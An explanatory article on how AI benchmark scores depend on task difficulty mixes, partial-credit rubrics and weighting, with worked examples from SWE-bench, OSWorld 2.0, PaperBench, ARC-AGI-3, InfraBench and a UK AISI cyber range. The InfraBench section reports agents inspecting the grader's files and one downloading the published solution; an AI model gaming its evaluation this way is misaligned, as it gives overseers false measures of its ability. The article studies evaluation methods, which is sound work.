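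The ranking of Inkling Small and Claude Sonnet 5 depends on the share of long problems. Inkling Small solves 13 more problems in total on SWE-bench Verified, but of the 45 rated over an hour, it solves 19 and Sonnet 5 solves 34. On the shorter problems, Inkling Small passes about 86% and Sonnet 5 about 80%. If these pass rates held, Sonnet 5 would lead once long problems made up more than about 16% of the benchmark. They make up 9% of SWE-bench Verified and 22% of the original SWE-bench, so with the original mix Sonnet 5 would win by about 79% to 76%. Luck alone is unlikely to explain the reversal, since the gaps at the easiest level and at one to four hours are each about three times their standard error. But this pair was picked from a list of 88 pairs, and chance will make some pairs in a list that long look more different than they are.

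OpenAI dropped the benchmark for other reasons. In February 2026, its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI blamed faulty tests and *contamination*, which means that models had seen the problems or their solutions during training. Scores have since climbed to 97%, and Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models because it is saturated. Such high scores are odd because at least 82 of the problems have tests that reject correct solutions. A model can still pass one of these problems if its fix closely resembles the original fix, which is much more likely if it has seen the original. The results by difficulty may therefore partly reflect memorization.

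### The score as an integral over difficulty

Sun and colleagues turn the effect of the mix into a general theory. They place every task on a difficulty scale $z$ from 0 to 1 and write $s_\theta(z)$ for the expected success of model $\theta$ on tasks of difficulty $z$. The score on a suite of $n$ tasks is then

$$S(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_\theta(z_i) = \int s_\theta(z)\,d\nu(z).$$

The integral is another way of writing the average, where $\nu$ is the suite's difficulty mix and puts a weight of $1/n$ on the difficulty of each task. This notation separates the model's curve $s_\theta$ from the suite's mix $\nu$. If $\Delta(z)$ is one model's lead over another at difficulty $z$, its lead on the whole suite is $D_\nu = \int \Delta(z)\,d\nu(z)$.

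A user may care about a different mix, which Sun and colleagues call the target, $\mu$. They measure how far the suite is from the target by the Wasserstein distance $W_1(\nu,\mu)$. This is the average distance that tasks would have to move along the difficulty scale to turn one mix into the other, if each took the shortest possible route. They prove that

$$|D_\nu - D_\mu| \le L\,W_1(\nu,\mu),$$

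where $L$ is the steepest rate at which the gap between the two models changes with difficulty. If the lead under the target mix is larger than $L\,W_1$, the suite is certain to rank the two models in the same order as the target does.

In the running example, suppose the easy, medium and hard tasks have difficulties 0, 0.5 and 1, and the target contains equal numbers of each. To get from the suite's 60–30–10 mix to equal thirds, 26.7% of the tasks have to move from easy to medium, and 23.3% from medium to hard. Each move covers half the scale, so $W_1 = 0.5\times0.267 + 0.5\times0.233 = 0.25$. B's lead over A is −10 points on easy tasks, 0 on medium and +40 on hard. The steepest change is 40 points over half the scale, so $L=0.8$, and the bound is $0.8\times0.25=0.20$, or 20 points. The actual distortion is 12 points, because B trails by 2 on the suite and would lead by 10 under the target.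 That 10-point lead is smaller than the 20-point bound, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the order stays the same, and here it changes.

In practice, the bound will seldom settle a close ranking. Someone who knows $L$ already knows a good deal about how the models differ across difficulties and could compare them directly. Even with an $L$ of 0.5, a distance of 0.10 allows a distortion of 5 points, which is more than the gap between many neighbours on a leaderboard. Sun and colleagues' version for real data adds a term for chance, which comes to 12 points for 500 tasks attempted once each at 95% confidence. The bound is more useful for showing that a mix is risky when it is far from the target and the models' relative strength changes quickly with difficulty.

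### Gaps in the difficulty range

A suite can also have stretches of the difficulty scale with no tasks. Sun and colleagues define the maximum gap $G$ as the longest such stretch and ask whether a suite could detect an improvement confined to a difficulty range of width $w$. If $w$ is no larger than $G$, the whole improvement may fall inside the gap, so no statistical test is guaranteed to do better than guessing, however many times the model attempts each task. If $w$ is larger than $G$, at least one task lies in the improved range, and enough repeated attempts will reveal the change.

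Sun and colleagues tested this on three mathematics competitions of 30 problems each. For each competition, they trained a model a little further so that it improved near a gap, then tested it with and without one new problem placed in the gap. In every case, the gain was significant only when the new problem was included. On the 2026 competition, the average rose by 0.208 points on the original 30 problems and by 3.427 points on all 31. One problem out of 31 is worth 3.226 points, so the model must have gone from never solving the new problem to always solving it. The experiment confirms that a suite can miss an improvement, but because they deliberately trained the model to improve near the gap, it doesn't show how often ordinary training produces gains this narrow.

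The Rasch model, which they use to estimate difficulty, implies that such gains never occur, because under it any rise in ability improves a model's chances on every task. If half of a suite's tasks have Rasch difficulty 0 and half have difficulty 6, a model whose ability rises by one point a year from 0 to 6 would have yearly scores of 25%, 37%, 45%, 50%, 55%, 63% and 75%. The gap between the two difficulties makes steady progress look like a slowdown followed by a recovery, but the score never stops rising. The Rasch model is an approximation, and real improvements can be concentrated in a narrower range of difficulty. The narrower that range, the more a gap matters. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* argues that, because mixes are uneven, people shouldn't infer a speed-up or slowdown in AI progress from the shape of a benchmark's curve.

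### What 25 benchmarks look like

Sun and colleagues estimated the difficulty of every task in 25 benchmarks. They ran 12 models of very different sizes on 21 of the benchmarks and used published results for the other four, which test agents. They compared each benchmark with a uniform mix, in which tasks are spread evenly from the easiest to the hardest. Ten of the 25 were at a distance of 0.10 or more from the uniform mix, and ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, was the farthest at 0.178. Eight had a gap of 0.10 or more. Six of those eight have 50 tasks or fewer, but the other two, HumanEval and a set of logic puzzles, have 164 and 250.

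The cut-off of 0.10 is arbitrary, and several benchmarks are close to it. The logic set, for example, has a distance of 0.099, and the typical error in these distances is about 0.011. The gaps have larger errors, from 0.017 to 0.041.

The distance also doesn't show whether a benchmark leans easy or hard. In the running example, a suite of 10 easy, 30 medium and 60 hard tasks has the same distance of 0.25 from equal thirds as the suite of 60, 30 and 10. The direction is visible in the distribution itself, which is commonly plotted as a curve of the share of tasks at or below each difficulty. The benchmark leans easy where the curve runs above the diagonal and hard where it runs below.

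Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, sorts the tasks in eight agent benchmarks by pass rate, the share of tested agents that succeed. All eight have more hard tasks (pass rates below 30%) than easy ones (above 70%). On CORE-Bench Hard, 30 of the 45 tasks are hard and none are easy. On SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, 61 of 65 tasks are hard. USACO, a set of programming-contest problems, has the most easy tasks, but Ndzomga's figures imply that it has roughly 80 of them and more than 130 hard ones.

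One of the eight is a 50-task selection from SWE-bench Verified. Most problems in SWE-bench Verified are quick for an engineer who knows the code, but most of the agents in Ndzomga's data failed more than half of the selected ones. Pass rates also go out of date, and almost the whole benchmark is easy for the models now at the top of Vals AI's table.

### Is an even mix the right target?

Sun and colleagues recommend the uniform mix only as a default for people who don't know which difficulties matter. They argue from the worst case. Suppose one model's average lead over another across the difficulty scale is $\rho$, but nobody knows where on the scale the lead lies. With any uneven mix, the lead could lie mostly where the suite has few tasks, and the measured lead would then be less than $\rho$. Only the uniform mix always gives exactly $\rho$.

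The proof is correct, but its conclusion depends largely on the choice of $\rho$. Because $\rho$ is an average that gives equal weight to every part of the scale, the mix that preserves it does too. If $\rho$ were an average over some other mix, the same argument would lead to that mix instead.

Whether tasks are evenly spread also depends on the scale. If a suite's tasks take people between one minute and 16 hours, about 6% will take less than an hour if the makers spread them evenly in hours, and about 60% will if they spread them evenly in doublings of time. Sun and colleagues spread tasks evenly in Rasch difficulty, which is reasonable but no more neutral than doublings of human time.

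Their scale also depends on two tasks, because they set the easiest task in each benchmark to 0 and the hardest to 1. If a large suite has tasks spread evenly from −2 to 2 on the Rasch scale, its distance from uniform is almost zero. Adding one task of difficulty 4 moves all the others into the lower two-thirds of the scale and raises the distance to about 0.17, which only one of the 25 benchmarks exceeds. Because the ends are fixed, the measure also can't show whether a benchmark needs harder tasks.

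There is some evidence that spreading a benchmark's tasks more evenly across its difficulty range can make its model rankings agree better with those of other benchmarks on the same subject. Sun and colleagues took eight mathematics benchmarks and removed tasks from the crowded parts of each one's difficulty range. They then compared how each version ranked the 12 models with the average ranking from the other seven benchmarks. The rank correlation rose from 0.890 to 0.930, while removing the same number of tasks at random gave 0.895. About 60% of the improvement came from one benchmark, Minerva-Math, whose correlation rose from 0.601 to 0.790, and three of the eight didn't improve. These results don't establish that a uniform spread of difficulty is the best target.

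A user with a specific purpose usually has a better target, such as the mix of tasks in a firm's own work or a cluster of tasks near a safety threshold. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a LessWrong post, points out that if a benchmark's 1,000 questions differ widely in difficulty, few are at each level. Its results are therefore noisier than those of a benchmark with all its questions near the level of interest.

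### How much each task adds

A task that every model passes adds the same amount to every score, so it can't affect the ranking. Adding 100 such tasks to the invented suite would raise A to 86% and B to 85%, halving the gap.

The Rasch model gives a formula for how much a task contributes to an estimate of ability. A task that a model passes with probability $p$ has information

$$I = p(1-p).$$

The chance of success changes fastest with ability when $p$ is one half, and hardly at all when success or failure is nearly certain. The information from a task is 0.25 at $p=0.5$, 0.0475 at 0.95, and about 0.01 at 0.99, so about 25 tasks at 0.99 give as much information as one at 0.5. The standard error of the estimated ability is one over the square root of the total information. With 100 tasks, it is 0.2 points on the Rasch scale if the model passes half of them, 0.46 if it passes 95%, and 1.0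 if it passes 99%. The formula is symmetrical, so tasks that nearly every model fails are equally uninformative.

Ndzomga tested whether evaluators could save money by running only the informative tasks. An agent may take many steps and cost several dollars per task, and the median cost of testing one agent on all the benchmarks with cost data was roughly $800. Ndzomga proposed keeping only tasks that between 30% and 70% of previously tested agents had solved. Ndzomga chose this range before seeing how well it worked, and excluded each agent's own results when selecting the tasks to test it on.

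On the seven benchmarks with enough mid-range tasks, the rule cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70%. Ndzomga compared the resulting rankings of agents with those from the full benchmarks, and did the same for other selections of equal size. Averaged over benchmarks and ways of splitting the data, the rank correlations were:

| Tasks kept | Rank correlation with the full benchmark |
|---|---|
| Mid-range | 0.910 |
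| Easiest | 0.894 |
| Even sample of difficulties | 0.875 |
| Chosen step by step to fit past scores | 0.842 |
| Random | 0.816 |
| Hardest | 0.638 |

Selecting the easiest tasks works well because on several of these benchmarks even those are of medium difficulty. On USACO, where the easiest and mid-range selections differ most, the mid-range tasks had a clear advantage. Selecting the hardest tasks works badly because nearly every agent fails them.

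The method preserves rankings much better than scores, so Ndzomga advises against presenting a score from a reduced suite as an absolute level of capability. The method also requires five to ten agents to have run the full benchmark first, and a sudden jump in ability can make the selected tasks obsolete. SciCode has only four mid-range tasks, too few for the method to work.

These correlations measure agreement with the full benchmark's plain average, so a reduced suite will have any compression or reversal present in that average. The selected tasks are also part of the full benchmark, which guarantees some agreement. Averaged over the invented models A and B, the pass rates are 90% on easy tasks, 50% on medium and 20% on hard. The rule would discard the easy and hard tiers and keep the 30 medium tasks, on which A and B are tied, so the results would no longer show either model's strengths.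 This risk is small with many agents whose curves rarely cross, but it is serious for a safety evaluation, because a dangerous skill may first appear as one model's success on tasks that all the others fail.

### Reasons to keep easy tasks

People may want a test to show whether a model is reliable as well as how able it is, and for this they need tasks that it ought to pass. Model A fails 5% of the easy tasks and model B fails 15%. If a job consists of ten easy tasks in a row, and failures are independent, A will complete it about 60% of the time and B about 20%. This is a large difference for routine work, even though the Rasch formula gives the easy tier little weight.

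Easy tasks can also reveal that a new model has become worse at something. Claude Sonnet 5 solves 76% of the one-to-four-hour problems in SWE-bench Verified, up from 50% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but its pass rate on problems under 15 minutes is 84%, down from 87%. A suite of only hard problems would not have shown this drop. It amounts to about six problems out of 194 and may well be due to chance, since the standard error of the difference is around 3.5 points. Evaluators could check by running the same problems several more times.

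Easy tasks are the most useful for distinguishing weak models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT OSS 120B both solve 14% of the one-to-four-hour problems, but they score 73% and 46%, respectively, on problems under 15 minutes. Developers of small, cheap models need these easier problems. Easy tasks also affect the curves that evaluators fit to estimate a time horizon.

A failure on an easy task can also point to a fault in the test. Brand and Denain found that some models often couldn't operate the tools provided for SWE-bench Verified, and each such run counted as a failure. On a hard problem, a failure to operate the tools looks the same as a lack of skill. When a model that solves difficult problems elsewhere fails many of the simplest ones, evaluators have a reason to read the transcripts before they publish the score.

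## Credit within a task: pass or fail, steps and levels

A long task has many parts, and evaluators must decide how to score an attempt that gets only some of them right. With *all-or-nothing* scoring, also called binary scoring, an attempt gets 1 if every part is correct and 0 otherwise. Partial credit allows scores in between.

The same improvement can raise a partial-credit score and a pass-or-fail score by very different amounts. Suppose a task has 27 steps and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others. It averages 95% in partial credit, but it finishes the task, with all 27 steps right, only $0.95^{27} \approx 25\%$ of the time. A newer agent that makes half as many mistakes averages 97.5% in partial credit and finishes 50% of the time. By contrast, a weak agent that improves from 10% of the steps to 60% gains 50 points in partial credit, but its chance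 of finishing stays close to zero.

### Formulas for checkpoints

In a hypothetical ten-step office task, an agent must open seven files, add up the figures in them, write a report, and send it to the right person. If the agent opens the files and gets the totals right but never writes the report, it has done eight of the ten steps, yet the person waiting for the report has nothing.

Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TheAgentCompany*, chose a formula that limits the credit for such an attempt. Their benchmark simulates a small software company and has 175 tasks, each divided into checkpoints that carry points. The score for a task is

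$$S_{\text{partial}} = 0.5\cdot\frac{\text{points earned}}{\text{total points}} + 0.5\cdot S_{\text{full}},$$

where $S_{\text{full}}$ is 1 if the agent passes every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. With one point per step, the invented attempt earns $0.5 \times 0.8 = 40\%$. An unfinished task can never reach 50%, however many easy steps it contains.

The best model that Xu and colleagues tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, finished 30.3% of the tasks and scored 39.3% on this measure, so its average share of the points was $2 \times 39.3 - 30.3 = 48.3\%$. A developer could truthfully report any of these three numbers. The bonus of one half is a judgement about how much finishing matters, and a bonus of 0.3 would be just as defensible.

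The grouping of steps matters too. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) describes a benchmark for web agents in which checkpoint $j$ has $S_j$ steps, of which the agent gets $k_j$ right. It reports a binary score and three kinds of partial credit. With $C$ checkpoints, these are the share of checkpoints that are completely right, the average share of steps right within each checkpoint, and the share of all steps right:

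$$\frac{1}{C}\sum_j \mathbf{1}[k_j = S_j], \qquad \frac{1}{C}\sum_j \frac{k_j}{S_j}, \qquad \frac{\sum_j k_j}{\sum_j S_j}.$$

*AgencyBench* (2026) goes back to pass or fail but sets the pass mark at 60% of a task's score. If the invented task has one checkpoint for the seven files and another for the remaining three steps, the same attempt can earn almost anything:

| Rule | Score for the unfinished report |
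|---|---|
| Every step must be right | 0% |
| Half for points, half for finishing | 40% |
| Share of checkpoints completely right | 50% |
| Average share of steps within a checkpoint | 67% |
| Share of all steps | 80% |
| Pass mark at 60% of all steps | Pass |

The share of all steps is the easiest of these to inflate. If the task's author splits opening each file into two steps, finding it and opening it, the same work earns 15 out of 17, or 88%. The scores from both rules that average over checkpoints would not change.

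Some benchmarks also link the steps to each other. In *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a step may have prerequisites, and if one fails, the steps that depend on it count as failed. An agent that sent the right person an email without a report would get no credit for the email. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) instead uses a later result to credit an earlier step. If the final file is correct, the agent also gets the points for reading the inputs, even when the log lacks the expected record of it. Neither rule stops an agent from collecting points for easy early steps and then giving up.

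### OSWorld 2.0 and its two scores

*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) presents a benchmark of 108 long computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim from receipts spread over several programs. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. The previous version had short tasks and binary scoring. Binary scoring seemed too coarse for the long tasks because it gives the same zero to an agent that makes no progress and to one that misses only a final verification step. The new version therefore averages 27.25 checkpoints per task and reports a partial score as well as a binary one.

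With $s_i$ as the share of credit earned on task $i$ of $N$, *RSIAgent* (2026) gives the two formulas as

$$\text{Partial} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_i s_i, \qquad \text{Binary} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[s_i = 1].$$

The binary score can't exceed the partial score, and in practice it is far lower. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best results in the original tests, with a partial score of 54.8% and a binary score of 20.6%. OpenAI has since announced scores of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 65.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If Astra's 72.6% is a partial score, it should be compared with Opus 4.8's 54.8%, and it is about a third higher. Comparing it with Opus 4.8's binary score instead would make Astra look three and a half times as good.

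A partial score alone says little about how many tasks an agent finished. If $P$ is the partial score, $B$ the binary score and $m$ the average credit on unfinished tasks, then

$$P = B + (1-B)\,m.$$

For Opus 4.8, $m$ is about 43%. It is 37% for Qwen-CUA and 41% for a larger version of the same model, calculated from the two scores that *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports for each. If Astra's 72.6% is a partial score and its $m$ is in the same range, it finished between 52% and 57% of the tasks. But a stronger agent may get further on the tasks it doesn't finish. If Astra's $m$ were 60%, the same partial score would mean that it finished only about 32%.

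The choice of rule also affects rankings. The table shows three models that could all perform several actions per turn, with a middle column that applies Xu and colleagues' formula to the averages:

| Model | Partial score | Half for points, half for finishing | Binary score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 37.7% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.5% | 31.3% | 13.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.9% | 33.6% | 18.2% |

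GPT-5.5 scores 0.6 points higher than Opus 4.7 on partial credit but 5.2 points lower on finished tasks. It also produced only a quarter as much text per task, so a buyer who looks at the partial score would see no reason to pay for Opus 4.7's extra output. However, the 5.2-point gap is only about six tasks and could be luck, and the 0.6-point gap is too small to mean anything.

The gap between binary and partial scores widens on long tasks. In *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 finished 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person under 45 minutes. None of the models it compares by task length finished any task over 163 minutes, even though their partial scores stayed high. Reported alone, the binary score would have been zero for every model on these longer tasks, and the partial score would not have shown that none of them produced a usable result.

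Partial credit also requires checks that measure real progress. If a task asks for the shortest walking route and the check covers only the stops, an agent can earn credit with a driving route. XLANG Lab and its collaborators searched for such loopholes by hand, by running tests written by coding agents, and by reading what strong agents did. They also looked for rigid checks that reject acceptable answers. These do more harm to a binary score than to partial credit, because one bad check out of 27 is enough to make a task impossible to pass.

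Two partial scores may still cover different tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* gives results for all 108 tasks in the June 2026 release, while *RSIAgent* uses 82 offline tasks from the August release. One of the 82 had no valid result after a setup failure and counts as zero, which could lower the average by up to 1.2 points.

### PaperBench and its rubric trees

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) gives partial credit because almost nobody finishes its task. An agent receives a published machine-learning paper and must write code from scratch that reproduces its results. For each of 20 papers, the benchmark has a tree of requirements, developed with one of the paper's authors. The root is the whole replication, the branches are the paper's main contributions, and the leaves are individual requirements, 8,316 in all, which a language-model judge marks as passed or failed.

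Each point above the leaves gets the weighted average of the scores directly below it, by the same formula that combines tasks into a suite's score. The weights express importance, not difficulty. Suppose that a paper has a main result with weight 3 and a secondary result with weight 1. Each has three equally weighted leaves: the code is written, the code runs, and the output matches the paper. An agent writes and runs the code for the main result but gets the wrong numbers, and for the secondary result it only writes the code. Its score is

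$$\frac{3 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + 1 \times \tfrac{1}{3}}{4} \approx 58\%,$$

although it has reproduced nothing.

Starace and colleagues included leaves for writing and running code so that scores would rise gradually as agents improved, though they acknowledge that matching the results alone would be enough to define a replication. A submission without the script for rerunning its experiments gets zero on every leaf about running code or matching results, but it can still earn points for its code.

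Credit for unexecuted code was a poor predictor of the rest of the score. OpenAI's o1 scored 43.4% on a cheaper version of the benchmark that grades only the code leaves. Its scores on the two versions had a correlation of 0.48, and on the fitted line 43.4% corresponds to about 25% on the full benchmark. So code that looks right to a judge often fails to run or gives different results.

On three of the papers, people who had or were studying for doctorates in machine learning scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, counting the best of three attempts, and o1 scored 26.6%. An all-or-nothing rule would probably have been useless here, because both would very likely have scored zero. The partial scores show that the people got further, but neither figure is the share of papers replicated.

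### ARC-AGI-3: levels and efficiency

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and goal of each game. Each game has levels that the player must complete in order. The score depends on how many levels the player completes and how many actions it needs compared with people seeing the game for the first time. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model doesn't lose points for thinking longer.

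If people need $h$ actions for a level and the model needs $a$, its score on that level is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right).$$

A model that uses as many actions as the human baseline scores 100%. With twice as many it scores 25%, and with ten times as many it would score 1%. The formula printed in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) applies the cap before squaring, which would allow a level score of 1.32, but the paper's text and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* give 1.15 as the maximum. A model reaches this maximum by using about 7% fewer actions than the baseline.

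The levels then count in proportion to their number: level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2, and so on. For a game with $n$ levels of which the model finishes the first $k$, the score is

$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right).$$

The first term caps the game score. A model that finishes levels 1 to 4 of a five-level game can't score more than $(1+2+3+4)/15 = 10/15$, or 66.7%. Without this cap, it could reach 76.7% by playing all four levels faster than people do. The total score is the plain average over games.

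| Levels finished, out of five | At the human baseline | With twice the actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| 1 and 2 | 20.0% | 5.0% |
| 1 to 3 | 40.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 to 4 | 66.7% | 16.7% |
| All five | 100.0% | 25.0% |

The first level has a low weight because it is a tutorial that a player can sometimes finish by luck. It is worth 1/15 of the score in a five-level game, and at most 1/21 in the actual games, which have at least six levels. This is the opposite of a rubric in which easy early steps earn most of the points.

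The squaring is more debatable. ARC Prize introduced it because a model that needs twice as many actions as a person would otherwise get half credit, which it considers too generous. But a model that finishes all five levels with twice the actions scores 25%, less than one that completes three levels in as many actions as a person and then gets stuck. The first model has clearly shown more ability to work out an unfamiliar game.

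Squaring also makes the score insensitive when models are weak. Going from five times the human number of actions to four raises a level's score from 4% to about 6%, while going from twice the human number to the same number raises it from 25% to 100%. A forum commenter, momom2, objects that the rule is therefore informative mainly near human performance. The scores at release support this. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest, at 0.50%. The total doesn't distinguish a model that finishes only the first level of every six-level game, with three times the human number of actions, from one that plays the first level perfectly in one game out of ten and finishes nothing else, because both would score about 0.5%.

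ARC Prize also stops a model once it has used five times the median number of human actions on a level. A model that would have finished later gets zero instead of less than about 4% of the level's credit, so the cutoff has little effect on the score, though it would have a large effect on a count of completed levels.

#### The change of baseline in 2026

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the human baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, as The Decoder reported, and no level score could exceed 100%. ARC Prize soon changed both rules. Its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives two reasons, drawn from nearly a million results on the public games.

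One problem with the old baseline was luck. On at least one level, a player has to make an early choice without knowing which option is better, and the wrong one rules out the shortest solution. A very fast human run may reflect a lucky guess, and if the baseline is that fast, one unlucky guess could largely determine a model's score. ARC Prize therefore moved the baseline to the median player who finished the level, taking the slower of the two middle players when the number is even. Suppose five people finish a level in 10, 20, 30, 32 and 40 actions, and a model needs 30. The model's score was $(20/30)^2 = 44\%$ under the old baseline of 20 actions and is 100% under the new baseline of 30.

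The other reason was that a player could beat the baseline by a wide margin on almost every level and still score below 100% because of one poor level. The higher cap lets good levels make up for it. If a model earns the maximum of 1.15 on levels 1 to 4 of a five-level game and 0.70 on level 5, its score is

$$\frac{10 \times 1.15 + 5 \times 0.70}{15} = 100\%.$$

With the old cap it would have been 90%.

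ARC Prize puts the combined effect at about half a percentage point for both people and AI. That is negligible for a person near the top of the scale, but the best model at release scored only half a point in total.

The change does not affect levels that only two or three people finished, because the second-best person is also the new median. In five of the 25 public games, only two or three people reached the end, so the baseline for the final level, which has the greatest weight, does not change. The new baseline also still excludes everyone who failed the level, as METR's task lengths do.

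This makes it hard to interpret ARC Prize's comparison at release of games that are 100% solvable by humans with models that scored below 1%. "Solvable" means that at least two people finished each game, not that people averaged 100%. In the public game sp80, two of 12 players finished all six levels, and most of the others got stuck early. Even if all 12 had played their completed levels at maximum efficiency, the game caps would have limited their average to about 35%. In another game, r11l, all ten players finished. From the published charts, momom2 roughly estimates an average human score of 40% to 80%. The gap between people and models at release was still very large, but smaller than 100% versus 1% suggests.

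The gap has since closed. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software around the model and 99.9% with software that preserves its reasoning between requests. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Near the top of the scale, the caps hide further progress, because a model that needs half as many actions as people scores the same as one that needs 10% fewer.

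### InfraBench: weights from pass rates

ARC Prize decides in advance that later levels count more. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *InfraBench*, instead let the results decide. Their benchmark has 12 jobs in running computer systems, such as repairing a damaged storage array. They tested 18 combinations of a model and agent software, with three attempts per job. On ten of the jobs, a program makes several separate checks of the finished work, and check $c$ has the weight

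$$w_c = (1 - p_c) + 0.1,$$

where $p_c$ is the share of all attempts that passed it. A check that every attempt passes has a weight of 0.1, and one that no attempt passes has 1.1. The score is the weight of the passed checks divided by the weight of all checks.

Gao and colleagues give the example of an attempt that passes seven of eight checks but misses the hardest. With equal weights it scores $7/8 = 0.875$, and with theirs about 0.53. Pass rates of 92% for the seven easy checks and 0% for the hard one would produce this result. The easy checks then have weights of 0.18 each, and the score is

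$$\frac{7 \times 0.18}{7 \times 0.18 + 1.1} = \frac{1.26}{2.36} \approx 0.53.$$

The rule does prevent easy steps from making an unfinished job look nearly finished. It also has several weaknesses.

The weights depend on which models Gao and colleagues tested. Suppose a stronger group of models passes the seven easy checks 99% of the time and the hard one 80% of the time. The weights would then be 0.11 for each easy check and 0.3 for the hard one, and the same attempt would score 0.72. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this and have frozen the weights so that adding new models won't change old scores. This makes the scores reproducible, but they still reflect what was hard for these 18 combinations in 2026.

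Some of the attempts used to set the weights were also compromised. In several, the agent inspected the grading program's files, and one agent downloaded the published solution twice. Gao and colleagues disclosed this and kept the results. Any check that an agent passed this way has a higher pass rate than it should, and so a lower weight.

A more serious problem is that a broken check gets the greatest weight. If the eighth check in the example rejects every correct answer, its pass rate is 0% and its weight is 1.1, the same as for a check that is truly too hard. No attempt could then score above 0.53 on this job. With equal weights, the broken check would lower the maximum score by 12.5 points instead of 47. Under all-or-nothing scoring, every attempt would score zero. The weighted scores would still rank the models in the same order on the job, but the differences between them would shrink,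 because the working checks together make up only 53% of the score. Someone should therefore verify any check that no attempt passes before it receives a weight, as with tasks that every model fails.

Difficulty is also a poor substitute for importance. Suppose one of the seven easy checks tests whether the customer's data survived the repair. An agent that destroys the data loses 0.18 out of 2.36, or about 8 points, while an agent that omits a piece of paperwork that agents often forget loses 47 points.

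One of the real jobs comes close to this. After a server at a university computing centre was rebuilt, its new identity didn't match the central register, which blocked access to data. Strong attempts restored access and passed 14 of the 15 checks, but they left in place a marker showing the incident as still open. Only one of 54 attempts removed the marker, so that check has a weight of about 1.08, and the strong attempts scored around 0.50. (If all 15 checks carried a weight, the formula would give these attempts at least 0.56, so some of the checks are presumably unscored.) The operators do want the marker removed, but they probably don't consider this as important as the rest of the repair combined.

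Gao and colleagues also report how often each combination earned full marks, which doesn't depend on the weights. The best combination, Claude Fable 5 with the agent software Claude Code, averaged 89.2% and earned full marks on 77.8% of its attempts. They also break the checks down by purpose. Across all combinations, agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked again, 80.9% of those on whether the repair would last, and 38.9% of those on cleaning up afterwards. The cleanup checks come from only two of the jobs, but the breakdown is more useful to an operator than a single weighted total.

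### Steps and finished runs in a 32-step network range

UK AISI gives partial credit for a simulated cyberattack that would be dangerous to complete outside the laboratory. The attack takes 32 steps to gain control of an entire simulated corporate network, called The Last Ones, and AISI estimates that people would need about 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports the average number of steps each model completed and how many runs reached the end. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16.

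Most of the increase in the average, from 16 steps to 22, comes from the three of Mythos Preview's ten runs that it finished. No earlier model had finished any. Those three runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6.

The average number of steps was useful while no model had finished a run, because only it could show that models were getting closer. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview later finished six of ten runs and GPT-5.5 finished three. That difference could be chance, though the newer version of Mythos Preview also completed a second network that no model had completed before.

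Counting steps treats them all as equal, though they probably aren't. Suppose every step had the same chance of success and a run ended at the first failure. A model that averages 22 steps would then have a 97.6% chance on each step and would finish about 46% of its runs. One that averages 16 would finish about 22%. Mythos Preview, which averaged 22, finished 30%, and Opus 4.6, which averaged 16, finished none. Both rates are lower than equally hard steps would produce, which suggests that some of the later steps are harder, but with ten runs each this is weak evidence. The runs also had a limit on how much text the model could process, and AISI found that models were still making progress as they approached it, so some runs may have stopped because of the limit and not because a step was too hard.

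The institute's chart marks the major milestones in the attack, which makes the average easier to interpret. Moving from step 15 to step 17 may mean little if both lie between the same two milestones, while a single step may give the attacker access to a new part of the network. Publishing the share of runs that reach each milestone would directly show how often models make these larger advances and where they get stuck.

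A count of steps also doesn't distinguish a step that a model failed from one it never reached. Mythos Preview at first failed to complete the institute's second network, which represents an industrial site. AISI notes that this doesn't show the model is bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems that came first. XLANG Lab and its collaborators addressed this problem by reading the records of individual runs. For each kind of difficulty in a task, *OSWorld 2.0* notes whether the agent handled it, failed because of it, or never reached it. Evaluators could also start some runs of a long attack partway through, so they can test a model on the later steps even if it can't get past the earlier ones.

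## Points and weights across tasks

Once every task has a score, evaluators must decide how much each task counts in the total. The usual schemes all take a weighted average of the task scores and differ only in how they set the weights $w_i$. The choice of weights determines whether model A or model B scores higher.

### Common weighting schemes

The simplest scheme gives every task a weight of 1, so a tier counts in proportion to its size. To make the tiers count equally, evaluators can give each task in a tier of $n_k$ tasks the weight

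$$w_i = \frac{1}{n_k}.$$

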